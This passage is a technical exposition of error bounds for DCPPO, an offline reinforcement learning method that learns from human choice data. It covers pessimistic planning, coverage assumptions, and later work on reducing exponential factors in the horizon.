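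The exponential comes from taking logarithms of small probabilities. Overestimating a probability of 50% by one percentage point changes its logarithm by 0.02, but the same error on a probability of 1% changes it by 0.69. For small errors, the error in the logarithm is roughly the error in the probability divided by the probability itself. Action values lie between 0 and H, so a bad action can have a probability of around e^(−H), and dividing by this multiplies the error by e^H.

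The appendix treats e^(−H) as the lowest possible probability, but the true minimum can be smaller by a factor of up to |A|. For example, if one dish is worth 0 and the other 39 are each worth 2, the person picks the bad one once in 289 evenings (0.35%), far less often than e^(−2) = 13.5%. Correcting this adds a factor of |A| to the error summed over actions in Theorem 3.3. The later theorems need only the error for any single action, which is still of order e^H |A| times the error in the probabilities.

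The anchor makes it hard to avoid relying on rarely chosen actions. DCPPO measures every value relative to log π̂_h(a0|s), and because a0 is worth zero, it is the least valuable action in its state and the one the person chooses least. In the two-step example with γ = 1, we would expect about 13 stops in 100 episodes. If there were only 9, the estimated values of both A and B would rise by about 0.44, which would overstate their advantage over stopping but leave the difference between them unchanged.

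Theorem 3.5 carries these errors over to the reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every state and action,

|r_h(s,a) − r̂_h(s,a)| ≤ √(φ(s,a)ᵀ (Λ_h + λI)^(−1) φ(s,a)) × O(√(λd) + (1 + γ) H e^H |A| d √log(nH/(λδ)))

The square root in front is smaller when there is more relevant data. In the tabular case it equals 1/√(appearances + λ), so with λ = 1 it is 0.58 for the stew that appears twice and 0.13 for the takeaway that appears 55 times. In the second factor, √(λd) accounts for the shrinkage from ridge regression, and the rest covers the errors in Q̂ and V̂ and the randomness of the next state. That randomness contributes only about H√d, so the factor e^H |A| comes entirely from estimating values from choices.

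Li and colleagues compare this with regression on observed rewards, where the second factor is about dH. They leave open whether the exponential can be improved.

### Later estimators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) partly addresses that question. Its method, GenPQR, estimates the choice probabilities with any classifier and then solves a Bellman equation by repeated regression. GenPQR's error bound multiplies the error in the estimated policy by 1/√p, where p is the smallest choice probability, compared with effectively 1/p in Li and colleagues' bound. The improvement comes from measuring the policy error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is more sensitive to mistakes about rare actions. The bound also covers only the average error over the person's own behaviour, a weaker guarantee than a bound for every state and action.

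GenPQR can fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of a single anchor's reward. The weights matter because the bound has another factor, the square root of the largest ratio of an action's weight to the person's probability of choosing it. If all the weight is on the rarest action, that factor is 1/√p too, and the combined factor is at least 1/p again. An average over common actions avoids this, but the value of that average must be known.

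Simulations in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also show that relying on a rare anchor increases error. An earlier method, DeepPQR, estimates the anchor's value using only the transitions in which the person took the anchor. With 40 actions, its mean squared error was above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) drop the assumption that rewards are linear. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, fits the action values by maximizing the likelihood of the choices while also minimizing the Bellman error at an anchor with a known reward. A second function estimates the expected next value, which removes the variance bias without a transition model. They prove that the statistical part of the root-mean-square error in Q shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N recorded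 transitions, if the function class contains the true Q and meets a technical condition that linear models and sufficiently wide neural networks can satisfy. The constants that include the effect of rare actions are unspecified, so the result doesn't show that one can avoid the exponential.

Kang and colleagues also tested GLADIUS, though only on simulated decision-makers. In a version of Rust's bus problem with 1,000 buses observed for 100 periods each, GLADIUS recovered rewards with an average error of 0.52%. With 100 irrelevant variables added to the state, the error was about 11%. Both errors are averages over the situations the simulated manager encountered. In one run, the data contained no maintenance decisions at a mileage of 10, and GLADIUS estimated the reward there as −9.36 instead of −10.

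Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that some questions can be answered without recovering the reward. In Rust's model, log π_b(a|s) can replace the reward when comparing policies, as long as the comparison uses the person's own transitions and discount factor γ. They also construct estimators with confidence intervals that are valid in large samples, assuming that γ is known and that no choice probability is too close to zero.

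A similar shortcut exists for the recursion that Li and colleagues use. It replaces the reward with log π_b(a|s) plus the entropy of the choice, which equals Q(s,a) − V(s). In the two-step example with γ = 1, this gives 0.56 for taking B and then collecting and −0.04 for taking A, which is the correct gap of 0.60. A planner for a person whose choices follow this recursion could skip both the anchor and the reward regression. If γ is below 1, the shortcut fails because DCPPO plans without discounting, and the learner needs to know the anchor's true value or reward.

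## Planning with a penalty for uncertainty, and what is guaranteed

DCPPO's last stage plans with the estimated reward r̂, using a method introduced in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020). The method subtracts a penalty from the value of actions that are rare in the data. Online learners often add the same quantity as a bonus so that they will explore rarely tried actions, but an offline learner can't explore.

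### What the penalty removes

Jin and colleagues show that the suboptimality of a learned policy is exactly the sum of three quantities:

- how much the planner overestimates the actions it chooses
- how much it underestimates the optimal policy's actions
- how much higher it scores the optimal policy's actions than its own choices, which is never positive if it always picks the highest score

The planner that picks the overrated fish stew (worth 0.9, estimated at 1.4) over a takeaway correctly estimated at 1.2 loses 0.3, which is 0.5 + 0 − 0.2. The loss comes from the 0.5 by which it overestimates the stew. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the errors and the choice. The optimal policy doesn't depend on the data, so errors on its actions are no more likely to be overestimates than underestimates.

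Now suppose that the planner subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) that is at least as large as the estimation error. It no longer overestimates anything, so the first quantity can't be positive. The price is that it may underestimate the optimal policy's actions by up to 2Γ, once for the error and once for the penalty. This gives

SubOpt ≤ 2 × the expected sum of Γ_h(s,a) over the steps of the optimal policy

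Actions that the optimal policy never takes don't appear in this bound. If the stew isn't the best dish, it doesn't matter that the diary records stew only twice.

### The algorithm

Li and colleagues call the planning stage Algorithm 2. It sets the value after the last step to zero and then does the following for each step h from H back to 1:

1. Estimate the expected value of Ṽ_{h+1} at the next state, by ridge regression on the features of the recorded states and actions.
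2. Add the estimated reward r̂_h(s,a).
3. Subtract the penalty Γ_h(s,a) = β √(φ(s,a)ᵀ (Λ_h + λI)^(−1) φ(s,a)).
4. Clip the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that anyone could still earn.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as Ṽ_h(s).

In the tabular case, the penalty is β/√(appearances + λ). With β = λ = 1, an action with an estimated value of 0.6 that appears 99 times scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. It beats an action with an estimated value of 0.9 that appears 3 times, which scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If both estimates are correct, the planner loses 0.3 in value by being cautious.

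With high probability, Γ_h must cover the errors in both the estimated reward and the estimated next value, so that

|(r̂_h + estimated next value) − (r_h + true expected next value)| ≤ Γ_h(s,a)

for every state and action. When the data include rewards, Jin and colleagues can use a β proportional to dH, up to logarithms. Li and colleagues need a β proportional to H e^H |A| d, because values inferred from rare choices are so imprecise. The two errors shrink with the data in the same way, so a single penalty with a larger β covers both.

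That β is very large even in a small problem. In the two-state kitchen, where H = 2, |A| = 2 and d = 4, it is about 118 if we ignore constants and logarithms. A takeaway that appears 55 times would then get a penalty of about 16, although nobody can earn more than 2 over the two days. Clipping would set the value of every action to zero, so the planner would have no basis for choosing. An action would have to appear about 14,000 times before its penalty fell to 1. A practitioner would probably use a much smaller β and give up the guarantee. Tuning β would also be hard, because the learner sees no rewards and can't try out a policy.

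### The guarantee

Theorem 4.3 of Li and colleagues gives the main result for the linear case. With λ = 1 and β as above, with probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt ≤ c (1 + γ) |A| d^(3/2) H² e^H n^(−1/2) √log(dHn/δ)

The proof starts from the bound of twice the summed penalty along the optimal policy's path. The remaining task is to show that the square root in Γ is small on that path. Li and colleagues assume single-policy coverage, which means that for some constant c† > 0, with high probability,

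Λ_h ⪰ c† · n · E_π⋆[φφᵀ]

The symbol ⪰ means that, in every direction of feature space, the data contain at least c† times as much information as n episodes of the optimal policy would provide on average. Each of the d directions then contributes at most 1/(c†n) to the expected square, so the square root averages at most √(d/(c†n)). Multiplying this by 2βH gives the theorem, where the constant c includes a factor of 1/√c†.

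Li and colleagues compare their bound with dH²n^(−1/2) for data that include rewards. This comparison makes DCPPO's dependence on d look worse than it is. The general bound in Jin and colleagues is also proportional to d^(3/2), and it improves to d only if the optimal policy's features span a limited number r of dimensions. Under the same condition, the d^(3/2) in Theorem 4.3 becomes r^(1/2)d. Not seeing rewards therefore adds a factor of (1 + γ)|A|e^H to the bound but does not worsen its dependence on d.

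The table shows how many episodes are needed to bring each bound below 1, with |A| = 2, d = 10, γ = 1 and all constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Steps H | DCPPO | Without (1 + γ), \|A\| and e^H |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁴ |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 6.3 × 10⁵ |
| 10 | 7.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁷ |

These figures show only how the upper bounds scale, and DCPPO's actual loss can be far below those bounds.

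Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the algorithm's suboptimality to the summed square roots along the optimal path is at least a constant. Their method is therefore within a factor of about β, or dH, of the best possible in the worst case. This lower bound applies to data with rewards, so it doesn't show how much of DCPPO's extra e^H|A| is avoidable.

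### How much coverage the choice model provides

In the tabular case, coverage means that every state and action appears in the data at least c† times as often as it would under the optimal policy. The short-sighted cook eats in on 45% of Sundays, compared with every Sunday under the optimal policy, so c† can be at most 0.45. The cook has leftovers on 36% of Mondays and eats them on 60% of those, or 22% of all Mondays, compared with 80% under the optimal policy. This lowers c† to 0.27, which makes the bound nearly twice what it would be if c† were 1.

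Coverage of this kind follows from the choice rule once n is large enough. Values lie between 0 and H, so the person takes every action with probability at least e^(−H)/|A| and will eventually follow any path that the optimal policy follows. But these probabilities multiply over the steps. Since the value at step h is at most H − h + 1, the guaranteed c† is only

e^(−H(H+1)/2) / |A|^H

which shrinks exponentially in H². For H = 5 and two actions, it is about 10⁻⁸, and the 2 × 10¹¹ episodes in the table become 2 × 10¹⁹. The theorem treats c† as an absolute constant, so its formula doesn't show this dependence.

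The worst case is less severe if every action has a certain outcome and γ = 1. We can then derive from the choice rule that

log π_b(a|s) ≥ V_{h+1}(s′) − V_h(s) − log |A|

When we add this up over an episode, all the values except the first cancel, and the first is at most H. Any path therefore has probability at least e^(−H)/|A|^H, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the same example. An action is unlikely only if it gives up a lot of value, and the person can give up at most H over the episode. The argument fails when outcomes are random, because the optimal path may repeatedly reach states that are worth more than the person expected.

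*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls a similar problem the "curse of horizon". Methods that reweight whole trajectories need an amount of data that grows with a per-action coverage factor raised to the power H. DCPPO needs coverage only of states and actions, which is easier if many paths lead to the same states. For example, the fridge can be empty on Monday after either choice on Sunday.

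### Infinitely many features

Li and colleagues extend the result to kernel methods for γ = 1, and the bound still contains the factor e^H|A|. How fast the bound shrinks depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how much each successive feature can contribute. If only finitely many eigenvalues are nonzero, or if they decay exponentially, the bound is proportional to n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors, provided the person's behaviour is close enough to the optimal policy.

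If the j-th eigenvalue decays only like j^(−μ), the rate is n^(κ*−1/2), where

κ* = (d + 1)/(2(μ + d)) + 1/(μ(1 − 2τ) − 1)

Here d is the dimension of the space of states and actions, and τ, between 0 and 1/2, limits how large the kernel's eigenfunctions can become. The bound shrinks with more data only if κ* is below 1/2. With τ = 0 and d = 10, this requires μ above about 6.8. At μ = 10, κ* is 0.39, and halving the bound takes about 440 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the usual rate.

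### Guarantees for comparisons

The closest results for RLHF with a fixed dataset are those of Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues, who both study comparisons.

| | DCPPO | Zhu and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | One person's choice at every step | Comparisons of two or more options | Preferences between two trajectories |
| Reward | Linear, or in a kernel class | Linear | General function classes |
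| Learner must know γ | Yes | No | No |
| Form of pessimism | Penalty at each step | Worst plausible reward | Worst plausible reward |

A pessimistic planner can consider every reward that explains the comparisons well and pick the policy with the best worst-case score. Li and colleagues say that Zhu and colleagues' result relies implicitly on sufficient coverage, but that criticism doesn't apply to all pessimistic methods for comparisons. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) analyse the same kind of pessimism for one-step problems. Their bound is twice the error in the reward parameters times a term for how well the data cover the policy they compare against. It has the same structure as DCPPO's bound and needs no coverage of other policies.

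Zhou and colleagues score every policy relative to a reference policy, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. This is harmless in a one-step problem, where adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response is best. DCPPO's anchor action has a similar purpose, but in a problem with several steps, a wrong zero point can change which plan is chosen.

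Li and colleagues note that an exponential factor also occurs in the work of Zhu and colleagues. With comparisons, such a factor depends on how much the rewards can differ. If rewards are at most 1 per step, one trajectory can be worth up to H more than another, so comparisons of whole trajectories can also lead to a factor like e^H, as choice data does in DCPPO. The method of Zhan and colleagues needs neither γ nor an anchor, but it requires asking people to compare trajectories.

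Some experimental evidence supports using pessimism with comparisons. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to fit the comparisons while giving low scores to the policy that exploits it. On a summarization task where the system picked the highest-scoring of several candidates, this raised the share of outputs that beat human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A weight in the training objective sets the strength of the pessimism, so the experiment doesn't test a penalty as large as DCPPO's.

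Pessimism can also give faster rates if the score penalizes departures from a reference policy. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) derives a bound that is quadratic in the accumulated uncertainty penalty, so a penalty proportional to 1/√n gives a loss proportional to 1/n. The method needs observed rewards and changes what counts as the best policy, so it doesn't directly improve Theorem 4.3.

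### Attempts to remove the exponential factor

The clearest progress on a factor like DCPPO's e^H|A| is for online comparisons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain that good responses are hard to tell apart when the learner compares them with a bad one. Under the usual softmax model, responses worth 5 and 6 beat a response worth 0 in 99.3% and 99.8% of comparisons. Against a response worth 5, they win 50% and 73% of the time, a difference that is much easier to detect.

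Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore learns a policy that beats the current competitor, uses that policy as the next competitor, and repeats this about R_max times, where R_max is the range of the rewards. To come within ε of the optimal policy, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to d·R_max⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in R_max, but ignoring constants, R_max⁷ falls below e^(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 22.

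DCPPO has a version of the same difficulty, because it measures every value against the anchor, the least valuable action. The method of Chen and colleagues can't be used here, because it requires new comparisons and a fixed record can't provide them. The record does contain some direct evidence about good actions, since the person sometimes picks one good action and sometimes another. For γ = 1, replacing the reward with Q − V could use this evidence without an anchor, but this shortcut would need its own proof.

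*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) supports the view that the feedback causes the problem. It shows that the exponential factor in an earlier bound for learning from comparisons disappears when the learner observes rewards. The factor came from converting errors in predicted preferences into errors in reward, much as DCPPO converts errors in choice probabilities into errors in value.

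For a fixed set of comparisons, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that the expected loss can fall exponentially in n, so reaching a loss of ε takes a number of samples proportional to log(1/ε). This holds for a fixed class of models and an exact fit to the data. The constant in the exponent may still be tiny when rewards are large, so the result doesn't remove the dependence on reward size.

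Exponential factors also persist in recent work on inverse reinforcement learning, which is closer to DCPPO's setting. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the length of an initial data-collection phase, and the bound grows exponentially with a limit on the reward's parameters. The paper calls this bound loose and treats the length as a setting to tune in practice.

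For choice data that DDC models describe, GenPQR partly improves the dependence on the smallest choice probability p, from 1/p to 1/√p. If a similar improvement were possible throughout DCPPO's proof, the factor |A|e^H in Theorem 4.3 would be replaced by its square root, and the number of episodes required for H = 5 would fall from 2 × 10¹¹ to about 7 × 10⁸. But GenPQR bounds only an average error, whereas DCPPO's penalty must cover the error for every state and action.
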